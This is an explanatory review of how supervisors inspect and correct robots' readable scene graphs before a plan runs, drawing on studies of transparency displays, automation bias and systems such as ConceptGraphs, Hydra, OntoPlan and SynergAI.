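# Supervising robots through a shared, explicit model of the world

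## What a supervisor needs in order to catch a bad plan

A robot that works among people and objects usually needs an internal record of which objects are around it, where they are and what condition they are in. In some robots, a person can read that record. Engineers can display it with the robot's goal, its planned steps and a preview of its movements, so that a supervisor (anyone with the power to approve, correct or stop the robot) can check them before the robot acts. This is meant to help the supervisor spot a plan that would do something unwanted. Whether supervisors actually spot such plans is an empirical question, and the answer depends on much besides the display.

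A person might ask a household robot to clear a table that holds some plates, a glass and a full bottle of medicine. The person wants the dishes in the kitchen and the medicine back in its cabinet. But the robot's planner, which turns a task into a sequence of actions, produces a plan that ends with the bottle in the bin. This plan is misaligned, meaning that if the robot carries it out, it will do something the person does not want.

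### A record that a person can read

A robot's world representation is its stored record of the objects, places, people and relations around it. The record is explicit when a person can read it item by item. It might hold entries such as "the bottle is on the table" and "the bottle is full". Roboticists often use "beliefs" as shorthand for these entries, which may be wrong. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial that uses a table-cleaning robot as an example, describes one version in which each entry is a statement that a neural network classifies as true or false from what the robot perceives. A planner can work directly with such statements. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can carry it out (a free hand before grasping), and effects, which become true afterwards (the bottle is in the bin). A common form of explicit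 record is the 3D scene graph, which *3D Scene Graphs* (2026) defines as a graph whose nodes stand for things with a place in a 3D map and whose edges link them.

Other robots keep no such list. A neural network turns the camera image into a latent vector, a long row of numbers it has learned to produce because they help with prediction or control. The vector may well contain information about the bottle, but no single number has to mean "full", so a supervisor cannot find the mistake by comparing the numbers with the table. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) classes such models among those that act without constructing an explicit representation of the environment's state.

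Other authors use the word "explicit" differently. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model explicit if it simulates how the environment will change, and implicit if it stores its knowledge in learned representations. By that definition, a model that simulated the future entirely in latent vectors would be explicit, even though a supervisor couldn't read it.

In *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026) argue for a world model that people can read. They think people and robots need common ground, a joint understanding of the task and the surroundings, and that an explicit record both sides keep up to date can provide it. This is a position paper and doesn't test the claim experimentally. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to keep the record light enough to update in real time but rich enough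 to capture what matters. If the record leaves out how full the medicine bottle is, for example, a supervisor can read every line and find nothing wrong.

### Three sources of a misaligned plan

Misaligned plans can arise in at least three ways, and a real failure may combine them. This is a working classification for comparing systems and experiments, not an established taxonomy.

The robot may hold a false belief about the scene. For example, its record may list a bottle as empty when it isn't, and throwing away an empty bottle is a sensible part of clearing a table. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) describes a real case in which a robot predicts that a door is closed when it is open, carries out an unsuitable action and gets stuck.

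The robot may also misread the instruction. For example, its record may correctly list a full bottle of medicine on the table, but the planner takes "clear the table" to mean "throw away whatever is on it".

The remaining source of bad plans is an unwanted means or side effect. For example, the robot has a correct model of the scene and the right goal, which is to take the dishes to the kitchen and the medicine to its cabinet. But it carries the medicine bottle on its side with the cap loose, and the medicine spills on the way.

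Different displays help reveal different causes of a bad plan. A display of the scene can reveal the false belief if the supervisor has another way to know what is on the table, such as standing next to it. It cannot reveal a misread instruction or a spill, because in those cases every entry in the scene is correct. A display of the goal ("table empty, all items in the bin") exposes the misread instruction most directly. *SHRIMP* (2026), a study with household tasks that included cleaning a table, offers some support for this. Participants rated a version of the system that let them view and edit the planned steps as more transparent than one that hid the plan (p = 0.026), and 19 of them said that seeing the steps helped them understand the system. Some compared the steps with what they had meant, then reworded their instruction. However, the rating measures how clear people found the system,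 not how many wrong plans they would have let through.

A display of the predicted outcome may be the most powerful of the three if it is accurate, because a picture of the bottle in the bin, or of a puddle on the floor, could alert the supervisor whatever the cause. But the robot usually computes the prediction from the same record that it plans with. If the record wrongly lists the bottle as empty, the preview shows an empty bottle in the bin, and the supervisor sees nothing wrong. If the simulation has no model of liquids, it shows no puddle. Prediction can also introduce errors of its own. *Is the Future Compatible?* includes cases where the model wrongly predicts that the robot will grasp an object or that its arm can move without obstruction.

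### From the screen to the stop button

A display can save the medicine only if it is accurate and shows what actually governs the robot's action, and if the supervisor reads it, notices the fault, and intervenes in time. If each of these five conditions were met nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would be met only 59 percent of the time.

Much of this list overlaps with *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets three preconditions for monitoring an AI system: the right information is available, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervening also requires that the overseer is able to act and that a workable intervention exists. The framework covers AI in general, and the paper tries it out on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. For robots, the link between display and action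 should be a separate item, because a robot can have a readable record that doesn't control its decisions.

According to *RoBoSR* (2026), most earlier systems used the scene graph to summarize perception or as an extra signal for planning, and did not fully base their decisions on it. If a supervisor changed a medicine bottle from "empty" to "full" on such a robot's screen, the robot might still put the bottle in the same place. In *SIR* (2026), by contrast, the scene graph is cut down to the objects and relations that seem to matter for the task, and the model that generates the robot's movements takes an encoding of this smaller graph as its input. A supervisor could see whether the bottle is in the graph, but not how the network will use that information. The same problem is worse with explanations in ordinary language. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*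 (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) warns that a language model's explanations can be convincing without reflecting the system's actual reasoning.

The remaining steps concern the person. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A broken stop button takes away causal power, and a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders takes away self-control. Time pressure can reduce both knowledge and power, since someone with two seconds to react may not understand the warning or reach the button. At the extreme, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes fast or data-heavy operations in which nobody expects a person to step in before an error occurs. The person can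 only switch the automation off or adjust its behavior from outside.

### What the person knows and what the screen shows

Human-factors researchers call the knowledge a supervisor needs "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's 1988 definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. At the first level, a supervisor sees a bottle on the table and the bin in the robot's plan. At the second, they understand that the bottle holds medicine and that the robot is about to discard it. At the third, they foresee that someone will miss this evening's dose.

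A transparency display is an interface that shows a robot's perceptions, goals, reasons or predicted outcomes. The best-known scheme for deciding what to display is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, developed by Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). Like Endsley's model, it has three levels, but they describe the interface rather than the mind of the person looking at it.

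| SAT level | What the display shows | For the robot at the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Clearing the table. Next: put bottle in bin." |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints behind the plan | "The bottle is empty. Empty containers go in the bin." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chances of success, uncertainty | "Table clear in four minutes. Not sure of the bottle's weight." |

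The reason at level 2 may well be the most useful line here. A record of a whole kitchen can run to hundreds of entries, and the reason identifies the one that determines what happens to the bottle. Chen and colleagues do not require all three levels at once. Their levels are separate aspects of transparency, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another. Under time pressure, an operator may do well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, extends the model to transparency in both directions, which suits a machine that works as a teammate.

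A supervisor can miss information even when it is on the screen. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the SAT model. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, and some of these found that more transparency improved it while others found no effect.

### Overtrust, automation bias and information overload

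Overtrust is relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants, so heavy reliance on a very reliable robot is not overtrust. Chen and colleagues connect overtrust with two kinds of error: failing to notice a problem because the machine gave no alert, and following the machine despite signs that it is wrong. In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) conclude that explanations should aim to align trust with what the robot can do, not simply to raise it. A good display of an unreliable robot should therefore make people trust it less. Sanneman and Shah also recommend measuring what people do alongside what they report on a trust questionnaire.

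Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it against the available evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard description of it as using a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that it is especially likely when the system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. A supervisor who has approved two hundred table-clearing plans that all worked has good reason to skim the next one.

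Information overload occurs when a supervisor is shown more than they can process in the time available and so misses important items. Every extra line on a display takes time to read, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information unless good design offsets it. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, however, only two studies recorded higher mental workload with more transparency, and the others that reported on workload found no change or a reduction. Low workload does not prove that a supervisor is checking carefully, because a supervisor who has stopped reading the display will not find it tiring either.

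### Counting the faults that people catch

The measure most relevant to the medicine bottle is correct rejection, which means refusing a plan or piece of advice that is faulty. It is easy to overlook in an overall accuracy score. In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 plans, 10 of which are faulty, first without a display and then with one.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
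| Faulty plans rejected (of 10) | 5 | 3 |
| Good plans rejected (of 90) | 9 | 2 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 86 | 91 |

Accuracy rises from 86 to 91 percent even though the reviewer catches fewer faults, because the reviewer now rejects fewer of the 90 good plans. A reviewer who approved every plan without looking would be right 90 times in 100, more often than the careful reviewer without a display, but would catch no faults.

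Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, can describe what has changed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight and distinguish sensitivity, how well people can detect errors, from response bias, how inclined they are to report one given the evidence they perceive. Let H be the share of faulty plans the reviewer rejects, F the share of good plans rejected, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the textbook version, sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), and response bias, measured here as reluctance to reject, is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. In the example, the display makes the reviewer slightly better at telling good plans from bad (sensitivity rises from 1.28 to 1.49) but far less willing to reject a plan (reluctance roughly doubles, from 0.64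 to 1.27).

Real displays don't have to work this way. Van de Merwe and colleagues report three experiments in which transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and none in which decision accuracy got worse. But an experiment can rule the pattern out only if it reports the two kinds of decision separately and includes enough faulty plans. With only ten faulty plans, a drop from five caught to three could easily be chance.

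In the example, the display prevents seven needless rejections but lets two more faulty plans through, so it does net harm if missing a fault is more than three and a half times as bad as rejecting a good plan. Rejecting a good plan for the table delays the task by perhaps a minute while the robot plans again, whereas approving the faulty one means losing a bottle of medicine.

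## Hydra and ConceptGraphs: how a robot builds a scene graph and plans from it

A robot has to turn camera images into an entry for a medicine bottle before a supervisor can check that entry. The software can miss the bottle, record it twice, give it the wrong name or keep listing it in its old place after it has moved. A person looking at the record will notice some of these errors much more easily than others.

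### What the graph contains

*3D Scene Graphs*, a survey from June 2026, writes a scene graph as

G = (V, V_g, V_f, E, E_f, [L])

V is the set of nodes, and V_g links each node to the part of the 3D map it occupies. V_f gives each node its attributes, such as a label, a color or a state like "closed". E is the set of edges, which usually have a direction, and E_f gives each edge its meaning, such as "on" or "controls". L sorts the nodes into layers, for example objects, places within a room, and rooms. L is in brackets because some graphs have no layers. Any of these parts can change over time.

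A small graph of the kitchen with the medicine bottle might have the following nodes. Each position is a thing's rough center, in meters from one corner of the floor, but V_g covers every map point that a thing occupies.

| Node | Layer | Position | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottle | object | 2.2, 1.1, 0.8 | "medicine bottle", full |
| plate | object | 1.8, 1.0, 0.8 | "dinner plate", dirty |
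| table | object | 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 | "wooden table" |
| bin | object | 0.4, 3.0, 0.3 | "trash can", lid closed |
| dining area | place | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | |
| sink area | place | 0.5, 2.8, 0.0 | |
| kitchen | room | 1.5, 2.0, 0.0 | "kitchen" |

Two edges labelled "on" run from the bottle and the plate to the table. Edges labelled "in" run from the bottle, the plate and the table to the dining area, from the bin to the sink area, and from both areas to the kitchen.

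This graph describes how things are but doesn't record that the medicine belongs in a cabinet. The planner has to get the owner's wishes from the instruction or from general knowledge about medicine. The attribute "full" is also hard to determine, because a camera cannot see into an opaque bottle. The survey gives a similar example of a metal water bottle that looks the same full or empty, so the robot can only know that it is full if it remembers that someone filled it.

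### From camera images to nodes and edges

*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) shows the steps clearly because it chains together separate off-the-shelf models. It starts with images from a camera that also measures depth, along with the camera's position for each image. A model called Segment Anything outlines every region that might be an object, without naming any of them. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turns each region into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar things. The software then uses the depth of each pixel to place the region in the 3D map as a cloud of points.

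The same bottle appears in many images, so the software has to work out which regions belong to one object. For each new point cloud, it computes two scores against every object on the map that the cloud overlaps. The geometric score is the share of new points that lie within 2.5 centimeters of the existing object. The semantic score is half the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors plus one half, which puts it between 0 and 1. If the highest sum of the two scores is above 1.1, the software merges the new points into that object. Otherwise it creates a new node.

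Two examples with invented numbers show how this can fail. Suppose the robot first sees the medicine bottle from the front and later from behind. The feature vectors have a similarity of 0.8, for a semantic score of 0.9, but only 15 percent of the new points lie near the old ones. The sum is 1.05, which is below the threshold, so the software adds a second bottle to the graph. In the other example, two identical medicine bottles stand side by side. Their similarity is 0.96, for a score of 0.98, and 30 percent of the second bottle's points lie within 2.5 centimeters of the first. The sum is 1.28, so the software merges them and the graph records only one bottle. Raising the threshold would keep these two bottles separate but create more duplicates, and lowering it would do the reverse.

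ConceptGraphs labels objects after the robot has processed all its images. LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes each object in each of its ten best views, and the language model GPT-4 condenses the ten descriptions into one caption. This makes the graph "open-vocabulary", meaning that captions can be as specific as "medicine bottle with a white cap" because they aren't limited to a fixed list of categories.

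The software adds relations last. It measures how much the boxes around each pair of objects overlap and uses this to pick a minimum spanning tree, the smallest set of edges that connects all the objects. Fifty objects form 1,225 pairs, but a tree over them has only 49 edges, so most pairs get none. A supervisor who sees no edge between the bottle and the bin therefore can't conclude that they are unrelated. GPT-4 names the relation on each remaining edge from the objects' captions and positions, without the images, so a wrong caption can produce a wrong relation.

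GPT-4 can also add relations that describe what people usually do with things, such as the paper's example that sheets of paper "may be recycled in" a trash can. By the same logic, a bottle captioned "plastic bottle" might get an edge to the bin. The graph would store this guess about habits in the same format as the measured fact that the bottle is on the table. An attentive supervisor could notice the edge and see that it might lead to a bad plan.

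### How Hydra adds rooms and keeps the map straight

ConceptGraphs produces a flat graph of objects. An earlier system, *Hydra* (Hughes, Chang and Carlone, 2022), groups objects into rooms while the robot is still moving. It builds five layers: a 3D mesh of surfaces, the objects together with the robot's own path, a network of places, the rooms, and the building. A place is a spot free of obstacles, with an edge to any other place the robot can reach from it in a straight line.

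Hydra finds rooms by inflating every obstacle in steps, from 45 centimeters to 1.2 meters. As the walls thicken, the doorways close, and the network of places breaks up into separate clusters, which become the rooms. The method uses only the shape of the free space, so it cannot separate a kitchen from a living room in an open-plan apartment. On such a map, an instruction to take the dishes "to the kitchen" would have no clear destination. A later version, described in *Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics* (2023), also classifies the rooms and ran on the onboard computer of a four-legged robot.

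Hydra's main advance at the time was speed. An older system by some of the same researchers reprocessed the whole map and took more than 40 seconds for a building of moderate size. In a simulated office, Hydra took about 75 milliseconds to process objects, 33 for places and 55 for rooms on a small embedded computer.

Hydra also corrects errors in its map. A moving robot's estimate of its own position drifts, so after a long loop through a building, the map may show a table half a meter from where it is. When the robot recognizes a spot it has visited before, it can measure the accumulated error. Hydra then adjusts the path, the mesh and the places together to correct it, recomputes the position of every object from the corrected mesh, and merges nodes that represent the same thing. It keeps an unmerged copy in case the recognition was a mistake. On a supervisor's screen, these corrections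 could make objects jump or disappear although nothing in the building has moved.

Unlike ConceptGraphs, Hydra relies on a network with a fixed set of categories. If that set includes "bottle" but not "medicine bottle", the graph cannot represent the difference between a medicine bottle and any other bottle, which matters most on this table, even if the graph is otherwise accurate.

Both systems are now dated, though later ones build on them. According to the survey, recent systems attach free-text descriptions to layered graphs like Hydra's. Some add nodes for handles and knobs, store the angle of a half-open door, record what the people in a room are doing, or keep a history of what has changed.

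*MomaGraph* (Ju, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a vision-language model draw a small graph for the task at hand. The graph combines spatial relations with functional ones, such as which knob controls which burner. The robot often can't tell which knob does so just by looking at the stove, so the graph may start with edges from several knobs to one burner. When the robot turns a knob and sees which burner lights, it keeps the edge that fits and deletes the others. On the researchers' own benchmark of household reasoning, the model answered 71.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 59.9 percent for a version trained only on spatial relations and 64.9 percent for one trained only on functional relations.

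A supervisor can read a graph of eight relevant objects far more easily than one of three hundred. But the model selects which objects count as relevant. If it leaves the medicine bottle out of a graph for "clear the plates", the supervisor will not see that the bottle is in the way.

### Planning from the graph

*SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a language model planning from a scene graph. The authors tested it in two large environments, with up to 3 floors, 36 rooms and 140 objects and fixtures. The language model starts with a collapsed version of the graph and expands only the parts that seem relevant, such as the kitchen. It then drafts a plan, and a simulator checks each action against the graph. If the plan puts a plate into a closed cabinet, the simulator reports the error and the model revises the plan. An ordinary route-finding algorithm finds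 the path between rooms.

The simulator corrects actions that the robot cannot carry out. The robot can drop a full bottle of medicine into an open bin, so this kind of check would not prevent it.

Scene graphs have since grown far too large for a language model to read at once. In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025) used Hydra to map a summer camp about a kilometer across. The graph has 314 objects, 15,944 places and 124 regions, and its full text is roughly seventeen million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They therefore put the graph in a database and had the language model write queries. For "Bring me the bag from the lounge", the model queries the database for any object labelled "bag" inside a room labelled "lounge" and gets back an identifier such as O1. It then writes a formal goal that O1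 should be where the user is, and a conventional planning program works out the actions.

This leaves a short record that a person could check: the query, the database's reply, the goal and the plan. The goal is especially worth checking, because the language model often got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the four leading models compared, turned 88 percent of instructions into the correct goal on a small indoor graph and 80 percent on the camp. In the other cases, the robot would have started from a misread instruction even with a perfect graph. Newer models would probably do better, but the camp's longer list of objects made the task harder for all four.

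*OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) ties the graph and the planner together more closely. Every category and relation in the graph has a counterpart of the same name in the planner, so "the bottle is on the table" means the same in both. On 150 tasks in five buildings, OntoPlan succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the researchers' reimplementation of SayPlan. Both used GPT-4o, by then an old model. Most of OntoPlan's success came from its planning stage. When the researchers had the language model write the actions directly, success fell to 31 percent. Giving the model the whole graph as text, instead of letting it query the graph, mainly made the system more expensive to run.

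All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned ran in simulation from start to finish without violating a precondition, but only 133 accomplished their tasks. The other 16 failed to do what the instruction asked, mostly because the system had matched a phrase such as "the book in the bedroom" to the wrong object or place. These mismatches matter for supervision because the planner could not detect them, but the person who wrote the instruction might, provided the display shows which object the robot has chosen and doesn't just repeat the phrase.

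OntoPlan can also ask a person for clarification. Given ten impossible requests, such as fetching a skateboard from a house without one, it asked for clarification nine times and made a plan for the wrong thing once. On ten ambiguous requests, it reached the goal eight times when a person answered its questions, but only once when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions. Twenty tasks are too few to give reliable rates, but the gap suggests that short answers from a person can help a lot.

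These results depend on a complete and correct graph, which Nam and colleagues took from existing annotations of the buildings. If such a graph has no skateboard node, there is no skateboard. A robot that builds its own graph can't draw that conclusion, because a skateboard may be hidden behind the sofa.

### How often graphs are wrong

Gu and colleagues measured this by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judge the graphs of three rooms and four offices. A label counted as correct if at least two of three workers accepted it. On average, 71 percent of the labels were correct, ranging from 65 to 78 percent across scenes. The workers judged 88 percent of the relations correct. Together, the seven graphs had 315 recognizable objects and 21 duplicates, with zero to five duplicates per scene.

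An entry with several parts is more likely to contain an error. If errors were independent, an entry such as "medicine bottle on wooden table" would have both labels and the relation right only 44 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues attribute most of the wrong labels to LLaVA. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so the 71 percent figure from 2023 is probably too low for a system built today.

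The larger problem is that these numbers all measure precision, the share of the graph's contents that is correct. A graph containing only one correctly labelled plate would score 100 percent. Hughes and colleagues also counted missing objects, and found that Hydra, when given the true camera path, detected 80 to 100 percent of the objects in a reference graph. A similar share of Hydra's own objects were correct. But the reference graph came from the older, slower mapping system, so any object that both systems missed did not count as an error. The tolerance for position also varied, from 20 centimeters in an apartment to 4 meters in a subway station.

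In *Relational Scene Graphs for Object Grounding of Natural Language Commands*, Kuhn, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) measured how much relations help language models pick the object that a description refers to. In five scenes with many similar objects, GPT-5 chose correctly 73 percent of the time when the graph listed colors and positions, and 85 percent when it also listed relations. The descriptions came from templates based on those same relations, which made the relations especially useful. When people wrote the descriptions, GPT-5 was right only 62 percent of the time, even with the relations.

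Kuhn and colleagues also had GPT-4o write relations from images, and some of the results would mislead a human reader too. One relation described a chair as being on the "left side of the table, closer to the camera", but the graph doesn't record where the camera was, and from across the table the chair is on the right. Another relation mentioned a red chair that didn't exist. The researchers had outlined a chair in red to show the model which one to describe.

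Entries in the graph can also go out of date. If someone puts the medicine away while the robot is in the hallway, the graph still has the bottle on the table. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) classes this as motion that a robot can perceive only indirectly, by later finding the object somewhere else. The survey reports that most methods still assume scenes that hardly change, and that change-detection software is sensitive to how its developers tune it. A "last seen" time next to each object would at least help a supervisor see which entries to doubt.

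Most graphs also hold a single estimate of the world and don't record how certain it is. Many robots do track uncertainty about positions, but in a separate structure called a factor graph, which weights each measurement by its reliability. Giberna and colleagues list carrying uncertainty from perception into the higher layers as an open problem. Often the information exists at first but is lost in later steps. Hydra computes category probabilities for each small cube of space, but gives the object node only one label. ConceptGraphs produces ten descriptions of each object, and if six mention medicine and four mention shampoo, the single caption that GPT-4 writes may not mention the disagreement. A display that showed the disagreement would give the supervisor a reason to look at the table.

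### What a person reading the graph can notice

Someone who knows the room can spot a wrong label fairly easily. In a demonstration by Ray and colleagues, a user asked a robot about the objects it had mapped and noticed that it had recorded a bag as a bicycle. The user told the robot what the object was, and the robot corrected its graph and fetched the bag. Duplicates are also noticeable, since a person can see one bottle on the table and two in the list.

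A supervisor can check every entry in the graph, find each one correct, and still not learn that the glass next to the plate is missing. To find the gap, they have to go through the things in the room and look for each one in the graph. Ray and colleagues describe an operator who wants to send the robot to a fire hydrant that the graph lacks. The operator discovers the problem because they have the hydrant in mind, but nobody may think to check for a glass that the robot is about to knock over.

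Larger graphs are even harder to read. Ray and colleagues consider graphs difficult for people to inspect directly, which is one reason they let users ask questions in ordinary language. But the supervisor then depends on the language model's answers. The best model in their tests answered 94 percent of questions correctly on the small graph and 83 percent on the large graph of the camp.

The software also infers many entries from other entries. In one of OntoPlan's buildings, it expands 2,908 stated facts to 19,394, so about 85 percent of the total are inferred. If the robot is carrying the medicine bottle, for example, the software infers that the bottle is in the same room as the robot. A mistake about the robot's location then puts the bottle in the wrong room too, and a supervisor would need to correct the robot's entry rather than the bottle's.

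None of these projects measured how well a supervisor catches such errors. Hughes and colleagues scored the map, while Ray and colleagues and Nam and colleagues scored the robot's answers, goals or plans. According to the survey, researchers mostly test graph quality and task performance separately, often on different datasets, so they rarely find out how much a given perception error changes what the robot does. The workers who rated ConceptGraphs came closest to the supervisor's role, but their job was easier because they judged individual labels and relations that the researchers had picked out. They also rated only what was in the graph, so they could not report an object that the robot had missed.

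## SynergAI and HICS-SLAM: people correcting the robot's scene graph

A supervisor who finds a wrong entry in the scene graph needs a way to change it, and the change has to reach the planner. Ray and colleagues demonstrated both. A user told the robot that an object it had labeled a "bicycle" was a bag, and a language model turned this correction into a database command that changed the label.

The edit changed the planner's input but not the planning program. Before the edit, a search of the graph for a bag would have skipped this object, but afterwards the search could find it, so the planner had the right object to fetch. The researchers staged this single run, so it shows that a correction can affect the robot's actions but not how often people would notice such an error.

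### SynergAI: clicking on an object to rename it

A wrong label is hard to correct in words because the person and the robot have no shared name for the object. The interface in *SYNERGAI* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows a 3D reconstruction of the room next to its scene graph. The user can click on an object in either one and then call it "the marked object", whatever its label.

In one example, a user asks whether the hanger is to the left of the ironing board, and the system replies that it can't identify these items by name. The user clicks on the ironing board and asks what it is, and the system answers that it is a mirror. The user types that the marked item is an ironing board, and the system updates the label. After some more exchanges, the user repeats the original question and gets the right answer.

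The language model GPT-4 Turbo works out from each message whether the person is asking a question or making a correction, so the user never has to switch to an editing mode. It drafts a rough plan, then calls one function at a time, checking each result before choosing the next. Four of its eleven functions edit the graph by renaming objects, changing an object's attributes, adding a relation or deleting one. Users can also teach the system things that no camera could detect, such as which of two cups is for coffee.

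None of the functions creates or removes an object. If the robot has missed the glass next to the plate, the user can't click on it or add it. The user also can't separate two medicine bottles that the mapping software has merged into one.

Ten people tested the system on scans of ten real rooms. After training, each person worked on tasks in three rooms, with instructions to inspect the system's perception and correct it. Each of the 42 tasks was built around a question about an object's name, shape, material or position. The researchers classed tasks as easy or hard by how many objects they involved.

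| | Easy (25 tasks) | Hard (17 tasks) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer before any correction | 8% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Success, judged by a language model | 72% | 47% | 61.9% |
| Success, judged by the participants | 91% | 72% | 83.6% |
| Replies that participants rated reasonable | 74% | 51% | 64.9% |
| Exchanges per task | 3.4 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

People could repair most of the errors, but about a third of the system's replies during the repairs made no sense to them. They succeeded less often on tasks involving counting and spatial relations than on tasks about a single object's attributes. They also succeeded less often, and needed more exchanges, when they couldn't use the mouse click. Chen and colleagues warn that the language model sometimes gives answers that don't match the graph, so a user can fix an entry and still get a wrong reply. Newer language models would probably do this less.

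The success rate based on participants' ratings is 22 points higher than the rate based on the language model's. The model's ratings may have been too strict. But if the participants were too lenient, some of them finished a task wrongly believing they had fixed an error, which is arguably worse for supervision than knowing that a correction has failed.

The corrections also helped with new questions. For example, after a user had told the system that a door was white, it had to work out how many posters were needed to put one on every white door. On 27 such questions, the success rate rose from 3.7 percent before the corrections to 45.7 percent after. When the researchers instead put the correct facts into the language model's prompt as text, the success rate was only 25.9 percent. This is decent evidence for storing corrections in the graph, although the system still got more than half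 of the new questions wrong. All of these tasks were questions, so the study doesn't show how the corrections would change a robot's actions.

### HICS-SLAM: adding a room that the robot missed

*Human Interaction for Collaborative Semantic SLAM using Extended Reality* (Ribeiro, Shaheer and colleagues, 2025) describes HICS-SLAM, a system that lets people add rooms to the robot's scene graph. SLAM, or simultaneous localization and mapping, means building a map while working out the robot's position in it. Extended reality covers virtual reality and displays that overlay graphics on the real surroundings. A legged robot scans a building with a laser, and the software picks out flat wall surfaces and tries to group them into rooms. An operator wearing a HoloLens 2 headset sees the result as a 3D model, which they can turn and enlarge with hand gestures. If the software has missed a room, the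 operator selects its four walls and confirms the choice.

The new room then becomes part of the calculation that keeps the map consistent. The software adds a constraint that the room's center should lie midway between its walls, and the optimizer tries to minimize the error

e = p_room − (v_x + v_y)

Here p_room is the estimated center of the room, and v_x and v_y together give the center implied by the two pairs of facing walls. The optimizer adjusts the graph to minimize this error along with the errors of all the other measurements. It gives the operator's constraint extra weight, on the assumption that people are usually right about rooms.

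On seven floors of real buildings, the share of rooms in the graph rose from an average of 38 percent to 95 percent. On one construction site, the software had mistaken a set of rooms for corridors, and the operator recognized them as rooms from the same data. But the researchers also decided by manual inspection which rooms should count, so the improvement mostly shows that people agree about what a room is. The method also needs four walls, so it wouldn't help with an open-plan kitchen with only three.

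The effect on the map's accuracy was small. The error in the 3D points fell by at most 1.2 percent on six of the seven floors and rose slightly on the seventh. In simulation, the error in the robot's estimated path fell by a reported 22.7 percent on average, but nearly all of that drop came from one of the five datasets, where the error fell by 77 percent. Across the other four, the total error fell by 2 percent, and it rose by about a quarter in one of them. Adding rooms makes the graph more complete, but these results give little reason to expect a more precise map.

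Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many people operated the system, and they leave user studies to future work. They acknowledge that if an operator picks the wrong walls, the error can spread through the graph. The only safeguard they describe is the request to confirm, which can catch an accidental selection. But an operator who is mistaken about the building will confirm the mistake, and the software will then give it extra weight.

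A third design starts from the kind of floor plan that building staff already use. *Pixels-to-Graph* (Longo, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes Pix2G, which draws a top-down plan from the robot's laser scans, divides it into rooms and links each room to the scene graph and the 3D map. It was tested on a legged robot in a garage and an office, without human editing or a user study. The plan should be easier to read than a graph, but a neural network fills in the parts of walls that the laser missed. If the network closed off a real doorway, the false wall could look like a measured one, and only someone who knew the building would probably notice.

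### Whether people notice errors on their own

SynergAI's participants were told to look for errors, and the system's first answer was wrong in 40 of the 42 tasks, so a participant who always assumed an error would nearly always have been right. By contrast, most of the entries that a supervisor of a working robot checks will be correct.

Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Happily Error After*, had 56 people correct a robot arm that had failed to detect an object. Participants compared a camera image with the robot's virtual scene, added the missing object from a menu and watched a simulated robot pick it up before sending the movement to the real one. This combination is useful, and it lets people add the kind of object that SynergAI can't. But each trial had three toy objects on a table, with exactly one missing from the robot's scene. The researchers measured how long people took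 to add it, so we learn little about whether someone would spot one missing glass in a whole kitchen without being told that anything was missing.

The closest evidence comes from a master's thesis, *Humanizing Robot Mapping* (Gruben, 2026). In two tests, ten people redrew a robot's map of a small test area that they could see for themselves. They had to clean up the map without being told which parts were wrong. They removed most of the noise, such as stray marks where there was no obstacle, but were less good at correcting walls in the wrong place. When the robot had drawn a wall at an angle, participants often kept the angle even though they perceived the real wall as straight. In the first test, some stopped while their maps still had clear errors, and one redrew only the walls that looked wrong because the others were "good enough".

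This looks like automation bias, since participants could check the map against the real wall. The interface may also have encouraged it, because participants drew on top of the robot's map and it is natural to trace existing lines. Gruben compared the maps by eye and did not count how many errors people found. The robot completed seven of nine runs with the redrawn maps and four of nine with its own, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

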